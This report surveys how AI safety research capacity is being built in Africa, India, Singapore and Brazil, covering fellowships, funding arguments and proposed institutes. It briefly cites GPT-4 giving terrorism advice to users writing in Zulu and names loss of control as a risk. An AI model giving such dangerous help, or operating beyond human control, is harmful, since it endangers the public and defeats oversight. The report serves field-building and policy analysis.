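# Building AI Safety Research Capacity Where Researchers Are Few

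## What research capacity is and why it is concentrated in a few places

AI safety research is work to understand, measure and prevent harm from AI systems. A few institutions do most of it, nearly all of them in the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Use of AI has spread much further, though unevenly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that in some countries more than half the population uses AI, while adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

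Universities, charities and governments have responded with field-building, the work of bringing people into a research field and supporting them there. Some of this work now takes place in the Global South, a loose term for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Some authors prefer the term "Global Majority".

### Narrow and broad definitions of safety

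How much AI safety research a country has depends on what counts as safety research. Narrowly defined, it covers severe harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One concern is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Another is dangerous capabilities, such as skill at planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A typical project is an uplift study, in which researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only the internet, assign both a safe version of the same risky task, and measure how much better the first group does.

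The broad sense of "safety" includes bias, unreliable answers and social harm from systems already in use. Kenya's government uses the word this way. It is working with Australia, the United Kingdom and others on an AI safety declaration and is particularly concerned with protecting children, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026).

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue for the broad sense in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), where they include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They expect many safety researchers would agree if asked, but find that the same researchers often treat privacy, bias and misinformation as marginal. They argue that the boundary matters because it affects who collaborates with whom and which experts governments consult. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review, found published safety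 research on a much wider range of risks than human extinction. Its method somewhat favours that result, because it drew mainly on peer-reviewed papers, and a good deal of work in the narrow sense appears only as preprints or on the web forum LessWrong.

Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, have narrowed their report's scope. The 2026 edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. This is partly because a United Nations scientific panel now covers the broader concerns.

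Definitions also differ on whether to include policy work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers only technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Work that makes systems more powerful is called capabilities work. The paper includes child safety and mental health but excludes policy research. A researcher in Nairobi who studies how the law should treat manipulation by AI therefore counts under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition but not under this one.

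*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) cites a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism to users who asked in Zulu. Zulu is a low-resource language, meaning that it has little digital text, and developers train and test their models less on such languages. This failure fits any definition of AI safety because it is both a dangerous-capability problem and a problem of unequal service.

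### The parts of research capacity

Research capacity is what a place needs to do its own research. Wiaterek and colleagues count skilled researchers, evidence on AI's local effects, and platforms and methods for testing models as part of it. A fuller list has seven parts: trained people, senior mentors, permanent institutions, money, compute, model access and local evidence.

Mentors are researchers who have finished enough work to tell a beginner which questions are worth spending a year on. A permanent institution is a laboratory, university group or public institute with lasting posts and a budget. Courses, camps and volunteer groups do not count, however good they are.

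Compute is the computing power used to train, run or test AI models, and the amount needed varies enormously by project. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* estimates that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing a finished model can cost a tiny fraction of that. The University of Cape Town's *Research & Innovation Focus* describes an African Compute Initiative that is adding chips for safety research on this smaller scale.

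Model access means being able to examine a model more closely than an ordinary user can. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models, though some company employees report little more access than academics have. Open-weight models ease the problem because anyone can download their parameters. Casper and colleagues estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so a researcher with no contacts at a company can still study the internals of a fairly recent model.

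Researchers in the Global South often start without local evidence, which is data on how AI systems behave and affect people in a particular place. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes people who work with limited compute and little labelled data, on models whose safety filters other teams designed in English. Their users write in mixtures of languages, such as Hindi and English, that the standard tests rarely include.

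### From a first course to a paid post

A student in Nairobi who is finishing a degree and has read a little about AI risk might start with a course from AI Safety East Africa, a volunteer group that began teaching technical safety and governance in 2025. That year the group received more than 150 applications, admitted 40 people and awarded certificates to 22. It had no outside funding, so its founders paid the costs, and when they appealed for money they asked for between $500 and $5,000. They attributed the small intake to a shortage of volunteers and facilitators. This first step therefore requires very little besides people who already know enough to lead a discussion group.

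The next step is a project under a mentor, such as the fellowship that ILINA, a Kenya-based programme, runs for recent graduates. The 2026 listing, *Junior Research Fellowship*, describes weekly seminars from April to June, then project work from August to November at 20 hours a week or more. Fellows receive personal mentoring and a $5,000 scholarship. (An AI system wrote the listing, so some details may be off.) The project phase alone takes about 350 hours, so the scholarship comes to roughly $14 an hour, and our student may well have to turn down a full-time job to take part. In a funding appeal, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the organisers sought enough to pay each fellow $12,000, which they describe as in line with similar fellowships.

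Local evidence is also part of research capacity. ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* includes projects that turn test results and first-hand data on AI's effects in African countries into advice for policymakers. If nobody has collected the data, the fellow has to collect it first.

The student could instead apply to a three-month fellowship in Cape Town on cooperation between AI systems, which ran from January to April 2026. AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* reports over 1,000 applicants for a programme that then had money for six fellows and room for up to fifteen. Each fellow cost about $20,500, of which 46% went to stipends, 9% to research managers' salaries, and only 2%, about $400, to compute. The mentors came from Google DeepMind, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, and the published budget lists no pay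 for them. At this stage, a programme with a donor can pay for fellows' time and computing power, but it has to rely on the existing centres for senior researchers.

The last step is a paid post, which requires a permanent institution. One candidate is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town. According to its *About the Hub* page, it offers PhD and research assistant positions and has 15 honours students, 4 master's students and 1 PhD student. A few people have already completed every step. Gathoni Ireri, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*, earned a psychology degree at USIU-Africa in Nairobi and is now a junior research scholar at ILINA. She also studies manipulation by AI as a research assistant at the University of Cape Town, far from Nairobi.

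### How the concentration arose

AI safety research grew up largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, around 2000. Nick Bostrom at Oxford took up related questions in philosophy, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. Until recently, most academics considered the subject fringe. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces its growth to communities interested in existential risk and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where money and work do the most good. These communities recruited through web forums, career advice and prize competitions. Anyone online could read the forums, but the jobs were in a handful of cities.

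Funding and AI companies both reinforced this concentration. Federal agencies in the United States showed little interest in funding the work, so organisations turned to a few donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds. DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco offered researchers more resources than a university could, and as frontier models grew more expensive, the companies kept their best models in-house.

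By then the mentors, donors and models were mostly in the same places, chiefly London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Hiring habits added to this concentration. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for a new team, told the publication Transformer that it is much easier to hire someone you already know. This saves employers time but disadvantages an applicant from Nairobi whom nobody in Berkeley has met. China has its own cluster, whose main institutions include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab.

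Governments joined in after the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Several founded AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced AI systems and research their risks. Some now use "security" in their names. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the ten members of the institutes' international network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members have since replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science", which the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents as a refocusing. Most of the new public posts therefore went to rich countries, several of which already had safety researchers.

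### Three kinds of place

Places with few safety researchers lack different things. Much of Africa has few AI researchers of any kind. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, puts African researchers' share of publications at AI conferences below 0.05%. A safety course there has few people to draw on, and universities may first have to expand ordinary machine learning teaching. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* finds meaningful safety activity in only five African countries: Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa.

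India and Brazil have many AI researchers, but few work on safety in the narrow sense. Brazilian groups that test models for bias in Portuguese would count in the broad sense. A machine-learning researcher in Bangalore or São Paulo can already write the code. A mentor and a post that does not set her career back might bring her into safety. India's government opened an AI safety institute in January 2025, as Okolo notes, but a new institute does not by itself bring university researchers into the field.

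Singapore has strong institutions and a small population. Its government convened the meeting behind the 2026 research agenda of Casper and colleagues, and the contributors include staff of four Singaporean universities, several public agencies and the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Host countries are always well represented on such lists, but few countries of Singapore's size could have supplied as many contributors. The number of people Singapore can train or attract limits its research capacity.

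South Africa falls somewhere in between. AI Safety South Africa reports growing demand for safety researchers at three of the country's universities, which gives graduates more opportunity than they would have in most neighbouring countries.

### Four views of what to do

People working on AI safety in Latin America have tended towards three responses, and the same three recur in Africa and Asia.

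One approach is to join the existing centres. A student in Nairobi, for example, would seek a fellowship in London or Berkeley and contribute to the research already under way there. Funders of such training often rely on the multiplier argument, the claim that bringing another able person into a field can achieve more than doing the work oneself. The risk is leakage, where people trained for safety research move into capabilities work.

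Another approach is to build separate centres with local laboratories, compute and perhaps models, on the theory that a country has little say over a technology it does not possess. The student would then work in Nairobi. Wiaterek and colleagues want a permanent African task force on AI safety and security, but they also want it to take part in international forums.

Others hope to change what the whole field studies. They would adapt methods from the existing centres to local languages and dangers, then send the results back. The student might test a safeguard in Swahili that its developers had tried only in English. Organisations mix these aims. The goals AI Safety South Africa lists for its fellowship include a route into the field for African researchers, a hub in Cape Town and an African research agenda.

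A fourth view is that something else should come first, such as basic scientific training, public services, or the power to check AI systems that banks, employers and ministries already use. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues for the last of these. It says that governments designed the new institutes to watch only frontier models, and so left the most serious gap in accountability in the Global South outside every institute's mandate. The claim about frontier models is too strong, because Singapore's institute has published advice on testing complete AI systems in realistic conditions of use. But that advice doesn't give anyone the authority to inspect a lender's software in Nairobi, and a person who wants that authority may see little reason to begin by training safety researchers.

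## The case for training people to join existing research centres

Suppose a student in Nairobi could become an excellent researcher on loss of control. People who favour the existing centres think she should go wherever she would do that work best, which for now usually means London or the San Francisco Bay Area. They believe research talent exists in many more places than research opportunities do. The number of applicants to the Cape Town fellowship is some evidence for this. Anyone can apply, so the number is a poor measure of ability, but the pool very probably included more people worth training than the programme could take.

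Good mentors work in only a few places. MATS, a research fellowship that runs mainly in Berkeley and London, planned to match 120 fellows with 100 mentors in the summer of 2026, according to its *Summer 2026*. The mentors' employers included Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit Redwood Research. A new centre would have to borrow mentors at first, as the Cape Town fellowship did, and would probably take many years to recruit 100 of its own.

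The case also depends on the kind of risk. When countries share a risk, the quality of the research matters much more than where the researcher works. For example, if a frontier model helps somebody release a dangerous virus, the outbreak could reach Kenya wherever it starts. If the model's developer builds in a safeguard that works, Kenyans benefit without having a laboratory of their own.

Training is also fast. Kairos (2026), a non-profit that runs several training programmes, estimates that its most promising participants now start doing useful work within about five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. Kairos is judging its own participants, and "most promising" can mean the top tenth of a programme. Even so, founding a university laboratory and filling its posts would usually take longer, which matters a lot to people who expect very powerful AI within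 a few years.

### From an online course to a job

Our student could begin with BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a free 30-hour online course taken over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, she would read and write for two to three hours, then join a two-hour video call with a facilitator and about eight other people. BlueDot runs groups across time zones and has trained more than 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022. It advertises no selection rate or stipend for this course. Its staff also introduce promising participants to employers and fellowship organisers.

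For those who would rather meet people in person, ML4Good runs bootcamps of about 20 people and scheduled one in South Africa for April 2026. Tuition, meals and accommodation are free. Participants pay for travel, with help for those who need it.

After that she might try a supervised project. SPAR, which Kairos runs, pairs beginners with experienced researchers for three months of remote, part-time work, usually 5 to 20 hours a week. In spring 2026 it offered more than 130 projects, with mentors from organisations including Google DeepMind, the research institute RAND and several universities. The mentors choose whom to take. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to between six and ten. Competition has since grown. Kairos reports 6,000 applications for its latest round,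 up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people. That would be around one in ten if each application came from a different person. SPAR's call for applicants mentions no stipend, so a student who needs an income has to fit the project around a job.

MATS is full-time and pays well. For summer 2027, it offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of compute, and free housing, food and travel for about twelve weeks. The stipend alone nearly matches what the Cape Town fellowship spent on each fellow in total, and the compute budget is about sixty times as large as Cape Town's. Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and more than 80% of applicants receive one. MATS prefers people to come to Berkeley or London and allows remote participation only in exceptional cases. People who want to work on policy have similar options, such as GovAI's *UK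 Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, which brings fellows to London for three months to do a research project of their choice.

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026, 804 reached the stage at which mentors review applications, and 126 (5.7%) received offers. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number of kinds of safety activity an applicant listed, such as courses and research programmes, predicted which applicants a mentor would shortlist barely better than a coin toss. This measure is crude, because it counts one serious project the same as one short course, but the result suggests that newcomers need not complete a range of safety programmes before applying.

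Another result is less encouraging for some applicants from the Global South. MATS asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored how closely their answers matched a reference order. Mentors shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth on this score and 3.8% in the bottom fifth. A very good researcher whose main worry is biased lending software in Nairobi could score badly, depending on the reference order.

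MATS says it looks for people whom "traditional pipelines might overlook", but it is hard to tell how many of them it finds outside North America and Europe. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* breaks applicants down by education and student status, but not by country. Neither do BlueDot's course page and SPAR's call for applicants. Supporters of this route could strengthen their case considerably by publishing applicant numbers by country, since finding overlooked talent is a large part of what they promise.

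The last step is getting a job, and places are again limited. Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact estimated in October 2026 that two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites an estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026. Some people do more than one fellowship and others return to their studies, so fewer than 2,000 new people will be looking for jobs. But the programmes are training nearly as many researchers in a year as the whole field employs, and unless the field grows very quickly, many of them won't find a job in it.

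Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. It calls this a conservative count. In April 2026 it argued that the field is now shorter of generalists, who manage staff and run programmes, than of researchers. The organisations that train and employ researchers therefore no longer all agree that their greatest need is more researchers.

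### The multiplier argument

Funders justify spending on this route largely by the multiplier argument. Asya Bergal gives a simple version in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). If you take a little time away from your own safety research and persuade an equally talented friend to do such research for the rest of their career, you almost double your lifetime contribution. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving, which funds such programmes, gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

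We can write the argument as an inequality. Running a programme beats doing research when

N × p × V > W

where N is the number of people the programme reaches, p is the average increase in the chance that one of them enters the field, V is the value of the career that follows, and W is the value of the research that the organisers gave up.

Bergal thinks that many of the people the larger safety organisations are now hiring could start or help start training organisations, and would achieve more that way, but admits to having no rigorous way to compare the two. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Bergal that he doesn't know how many of them could do it, though he thought that those who could should strongly consider it. The work that an experienced safety researcher gives up to teach may be more valuable in Nairobi than in London, because the researcher might be one of very few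 people there able to advise the government. The teaching may also be worth more, because the students have fewer alternatives.

V depends on the recruits' ability. Bergal's example assumes a friend as talented as you, and a programme that mostly attracts weaker researchers gains much less. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, argues that the best people in a field produce far more than their peers. If so, a few participants produce most of a programme's value, and it makes sense to search for them in as many countries as possible.

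V also depends on who would otherwise have had the job. If our student takes a post in London that another good candidate would have filled, the field gains only the difference between the two. 80,000 Hours expects that difference to be large, because few applicants have the skills employers want and those few tend to get several offers. The difference was probably larger when there were fewer fellowships. With around 2,000 research fellows in a single year, the runner-up for a junior research post may be nearly as good as the person hired.

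The hardest number to find is p. 80,000 Hours gives a worked example using BlueDot, an organisation with seven staff. It counts over 7,000 people who have come into contact with BlueDot's courses, close to 1,000 of whom now work full-time in the field. If the courses made each of those 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, that would be equivalent to nearly 100 whole careers.

The 10% is an assumption. At 1%, the total falls to 10 careers, which is still more than one for each of the seven staff. The figure of nearly 1,000 people may also be too high, since BlueDot's course page says only that "100s" of its former participants now work on making AI go well. With 300 people and 1%, the total is three careers for the seven staff, and teaching is no longer clearly better than research.

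The reach of BlueDot's courses also suggests that p is low for many participants. If nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni work in a field of two to three thousand people, between a third and a half of the field has taken a BlueDot course. Courses that so many people take will include plenty who had already decided to enter the field and wanted a quick introduction.

### Surveys of how people entered the field

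Coefficient Giving has tried to learn how often programmes change people's careers by asking people what influenced them. It ran the first of two surveys in 2020, when it was called Open Philanthropy. It asked advisers in several fields, some of whom worked at organisations the survey asked about, to recommend people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good. It invited 242 people, offered each of them $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours, and received 217 replies. The respondents worked, or hoped to work, in several areas, including risks from AI, biosecurity and building the effective altruism movement.

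Contact with particular people and places mattered a lot to the respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that when respondents divided up the credit for their largest influences, about 40% went to organisations and 30% to specific people they had dealt with directly. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of the credit given to local effective altruism groups. Of the respondents, 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities.

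Somebody who thinks talent is widespread could take this as a sign of how narrowly the field has searched, but the survey can't confirm that because advisers recommended people they knew. They would have missed a good researcher in Nairobi whom none of them had met.

The 2023 survey covered 329 people, including employees of AI companies, staff of safety and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. In answer to an open-ended question, respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. The most common answers were university groups (25% of respondents), 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%).

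Only six people, or 2%, named MATS, and five named an online course called AGISF. This is partly because the survey mostly picked up influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was just starting. The survey therefore offers very little direct evidence about the courses and fellowships that a student in Nairobi could use. The main successes it found were student groups, career advice and conferences, and the 2020 results suggest that the most influential student groups were at universities she doesn't attend.

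The fact that 60% named a funded programme does not by itself show that funded programmes cause people to enter the field, because everyone who answered had already entered it or seemed likely to. Suppose 100 students join a university group and five go on to work in AI safety. If all five name the group, it looks very successful, even if they joined because they already meant to do this work. The other 95 never receive the survey, and neither does anyone the group put off. Rose acknowledges this about the 2020 survey, calling its results "primarily data about success stories".

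MATS could use its waiting list as a comparison group. In summer 2026, its mentors shortlisted 189 people, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on the waiting list. Those with offers ranked higher, so the two groups aren't identical, but mentors thought both good enough to consider. Following both groups for several years would give a much better estimate of what a place in the programme adds than asking successful fellows what influenced them.

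Coefficient Giving was also assessing its own grants. It found some of the respondents through organisations it funds, and respondents who knew who was asking may have thought of those organisations first. Bergal points out both problems and says the team tries to correct for some of this in its own work, but the published 60% is uncorrected. 80,000 Hours, which cites the survey as evidence that this kind of work succeeds, also has an interest in the result, because Coefficient Giving funds it and respondents named it more often than any other organisation.

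Individual stories are good evidence that programmes sometimes make a difference. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, told Bergal that the organisation "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed its research plan and found its first staff. Ryan Kidd helped to run an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland in Australia during a physics PhD, joined the pilot of MATS, attended a workshop in Berkeley, and now directs MATS. Bergal says these stories are to some extent cherry-picked. They show that p is above zero for some people, but a funder deciding between a fellowship and a research grant needs to know roughly how large p is on average, which the surveys don't provide. The multiplier argument can hold even if p is fairly low, as the BlueDot example shows, provided that the recruits are able and there are jobs for them.

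### The loss to the places people leave

This route may also take able people away from places that have very few. If our student moves to London, Kenya loses a researcher who could have supervised students and gathered local evidence that nobody has yet collected. She also has a financial incentive to leave. The MATS stipend is nearly four times the scholarship that ILINA offers in Kenya, for a much shorter programme. Kairos hires people to work remotely, but it pays generalists up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, compared with a base range of $105,000 to $145,000.

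A supporter of this route can reply that Kenya loses less than it seems. With no mentor or research post at home, the student might well have gone into banking or ordinary software work, in which case Kenya would not have had a safety researcher even if she had stayed. If she helps to make frontier models safer, people in Kenya benefit too. She can also supervise students in Nairobi from London, since SPAR already runs on remote mentoring, and she may eventually go back.

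This is a good reply for risks that all countries share. It is weaker for failures such as GPT-4 giving terrorism advice in Zulu, which a team in London could easily miss if none of its members speaks the language.

Anyone who accepts the multiplier argument also has reason to worry about people leaving. If recruiting able researchers is worth more than doing research, then losing a future mentor harms a place more than losing a researcher. One more mentor makes little difference to a programme in London or Berkeley that already has a hundred, but in a city with almost none, the same person could give dozens of students their first chance to do supervised research. Supporters of the argument should therefore want some of the people who train abroad to return, provided that an institution at home can employ them.

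## The case for building national and regional institutions

Suppose our student did go to London, spent five years in a good research group and now wants to work in Nairobi. She needs an employer. AI Safety East Africa had no posts to offer its students, and if its volunteers took jobs elsewhere the course would probably end. A laboratory with a budget could hire her, pay her to supervise students and replace her when she left. This is one reason some people would fund institutions before funding more courses.

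A health ministry deciding whether clinics should use an AI system needs to know how it behaves in the languages patients speak. If nobody in the country can test it, the ministry has to trust the seller or rely on tests from abroad. Wiaterek and colleagues mainly argue that African governments are often in this position, because there is too little research on how AI risks could play out in their countries to guide policy.

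The ministry could ask a foreign institute for help, but it might not get any. Before the network's first meeting in November 2024, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that members might do best to share their methods for testing national security risks only with institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. This makes sense because a description of how to get dangerous help from a model is itself dangerous, but it would leave countries outside those arrangements without access to the methods.

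Foreign institutes also change their priorities. The United Kingdom renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and excluded bias from its remit, as Kore and Dhawan report in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. A Kenyan regulator worried about biased lending software can therefore expect little help from the institute. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, wrote that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" as the network's discussions went on. A government body can be expected to promote its own country's interests, which gives other countries a reason to want a body of their own.

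Britain's institute is the obvious model. It began as a taskforce in April 2023, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, persuaded the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to promise it access to their models before release. By mid-2024, according to Kore and Dhawan, it had more than 30 technical researchers, had released open-source software for testing models, and had announced an office in Silicon Valley.

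Very few governments could copy this, because London already had DeepMind and many of the world's safety researchers, and few heads of government could have obtained those promises. The British case is good evidence of what a well-funded institute can do where researchers are plentiful, but much weaker evidence that founding an institute will produce researchers where there are hardly any.

### Two plans for Africa

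Wiaterek and colleagues published their three-stage proposal in May 2025, a month after a summit in Kigali endorsed the Africa AI Council. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, had started the Council to coordinate the continent's work on AI.

The Council would begin by convening a temporary working group, which could start at once because its members would be people already working on AI safety in Africa. The group would draft a common African position, advise the Council and represent it at international meetings.

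The Council would then set up a permanent task force to check that AI models used in Africa meet safety standards, and to do the research that governments lack. Wiaterek and colleagues suggest building on existing groups, including ILINA in Kenya and the Wits MIND Institute in South Africa.

Finally, individual countries would create their own safety units with the task force's help. As these units gained experience, the task force would become a forum for them to compare methods.

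The case for starting with regional institutions is mostly about speed and cost. Other advisers had recommended that countries take one to two years, or longer, to build national AI governance. Wiaterek and colleagues consider this too slow and think a pooled regional team could start sooner and use scarce experts better.

One difficulty is the choice of host. Smart Africa's chief executive, Lacina Koné, describes the Council's purpose as using AI to transform African economies, and Wiaterek and colleagues expect the Council to avoid heavy regulation. A safety team inside it would sometimes have to tell colleagues that a product they were promoting was unsafe. Funding is another difficulty. The proposal covers practical questions about the task force, such as its host, its independence and how to recruit good people, but not who would pay for it. The Council does not appear to have convened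 either the working group or the task force by December 2026.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, also from 2025, proposes starting with a permanent African AI safety institute. The institute would test models developed in Africa, study the region's risks and advise governments. It would also try to secure enough compute to run automated tests of frontier models. Wiaterek and Abungu are among the paper's 25 contributors, so the two proposals are not independent support for the same idea.

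The institute is one of five points in the plan. The others are:

- a policy approach that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first
- public education about AI
- an early warning system for fake content and coordinated disinformation, with benchmarks (standard tests) in at least 25 African languages
- a yearly forum on AI safety and security for all 55 members of the African Union

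The forum would run for at least ten years and publish an annual report on the state of AI safety in Africa. It would also negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all its members, which could matter more than its meetings. Malawi alone can offer a company very little in return for better safeguards or closer access to a model, but fifty-five countries negotiating together could offer much more if they managed to agree on what they wanted.

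The African Union had already committed to part of this. Its 2024 Continental AI Strategy called for an annual conference on AI safety and an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security. The Union has since appointed the experts, but the conference was still only a recommendation a year later, when the five-point plan called for it again.

Most of the visible progress since then has come from charities, universities and small groups of countries. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African non-profit that led the work on the five-point plan, opened a free online course on responsible AI. The center planned for 200 people and accepted more than 1,000, according to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). In July 2026, six francophone West African countries agreed on common principles for governing AI in an initiative led by the advocacy organisation Niyel, according to Whitehead's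 *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* (2026).

Eswatini has launched a standards centre, which Omelo describes in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* as partly an effort to depend less on outside assessments. The new Africa Public Interest AI Council, which is separate from the Africa AI Council, will advise governments on AI rules, according to Njaaga in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*

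None of these is the continental institute that the plan proposed. Both proposals were meant to pool a small number of experts, but several new bodies that each need staff, funders and advisers could easily spread those experts more thinly.

### The hub in Cape Town

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is the closest match to the two proposals. The University of Cape Town's AI Initiative and the Global Center on AI Governance set it up soon after the five-point plan appeared. Jonathan Shock of the university and Rachel Adams, the Center's chief executive, lead it. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry fund it through a multi-year grant.

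The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is small. The Global Center on AI Governance has a team of 13 for all its work, and the hub is one of three major projects that the same two funders support. The hub's page gives no budget. Its planned programmes include an honours course in AI safety (in South Africa, a year of study after a first degree), training for African policymakers in AI diplomacy, and workshops on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The hub also offers computing resources to people who study AI risks in African settings.

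Much of its current research concerns harm to women and girls. Researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" and use what they hear to build a register and classification of harms. They then look for harms that existing policies fail to address. This is safety research in the broad sense, and it produces local evidence that a team in London would find very hard to collect.

The hub partly solves the employment problem. Our student could apply there, and the university will still exist when the grant ends, but she will keep her job only if the university or another funder takes over her salary. The hub has only one PhD place, so most of its graduates who want to become senior researchers will have to continue elsewhere.

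Two foreign governments fund the hub, which is awkward for anyone who wants an institution in order to depend less on foreign governments. They could lose interest in the subject, as the British government did with testing for bias. The hub is also not a state body, so it can advise a ministry but cannot make a company or a police force hand over a system for testing.

### India's institute without a centre

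India has tried to build an institute out of universities that already exist. By December 2024 the government had consulted companies, academics, civil society and international bodies about how such an institute should work, according to a written answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament. The government announced the plan the following month. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke model in which the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, runs the hub, and universities, research bodies and companies join to take on projects.

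In its later call for partners, IndiaAI refers to the partners' teams as "cells". The institute would divide the work among them according to each cell's expertise and what it had offered to do, and could change the division as needs changed. For example, a department that specialises in machine unlearning (removing particular information from a trained model) could work on that while another tested systems for bias.

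The design suits a country with many AI researchers but few who work on safety. A professor in Chennai could lead a cell without giving up her permanent job, and her students and computers would already be there. The government would not have to compete with companies to hire a large permanent staff. India also has far more computing power to offer than most countries in the Global South. The institute's announcement came with news that more than 18,000 specialised chips were available through the IndiaAI Mission, although these were for AI work in general.

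The Press Information Bureau (2025), the Indian government's press office, reports that a second call for projects on safe and trusted AI drew more than 400 proposals, of which a committee selected five, or about one in eighty. Many of the rest may have been weak, but it would be surprising if only five were worth funding. A lack of willing applicants is not what limits safety research, broadly defined, in India.

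Progress then slowed. In October 2026, Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said that 13 projects were in place and that more would follow the "formal constitution" of the institute, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The written answer of 2024 listed eight themes for the first round of projects. If each theme had one project, the 13 are those eight plus the five chosen in 2025, and the programme had added no projects for a year.

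Shrivastava was speaking 20 months after the government announced the institute, so accounts that date it to January 2025 are describing the announcement. At the same event Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had produced no AI safety benchmark of its own. How fair this is depends on what counts as a safety benchmark, but a working institute could have given a cell the job of producing one by now.

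A few days earlier, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), had argued that if India waited, other countries would define what AI safety means for the developing world. The government's rule-making is also late. On 8 October the minister responsible promised a consultation paper on AI within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, when the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to the Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

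India has funded a modest set of research projects but has no functioning centre to coordinate them. A university department can do good research on machine unlearning without a centre, but it is much less likely to test a new model in the week of its release or to brief a minister about it, because neither task is anyone's main job there.

### Singapore, Kenya and Brazil

Singapore also started from an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, which Kore and Dhawan list among those that do the work of a safety institute under another name. The Singaporean institute has since specialised in testing whole AI systems. A bank's chatbot, for example, combines a model with the bank's instructions, documents and surrounding software, and it can fail in ways that the model alone would not.

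According to UK AISI's summary, the institute advises testers to work out which risks matter for the particular system, build a realistic test environment, and measure both the result and how the system reached it. Testers should score the answers with a combination of fixed rules, AI graders and human judges. Testing of this kind is a sensible speciality for a small state because it requires the cooperation of a local bank or hospital rather than early access to a frontier model.

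Singapore and Kenya belong to the institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator when the name changed in December 2025, according to the UK government. Members mainly use the network to compare methods. They met in San Diego that month and in Seoul in mid-2026, and had finished their first joint guidance on testing AI models by the Seoul meeting.

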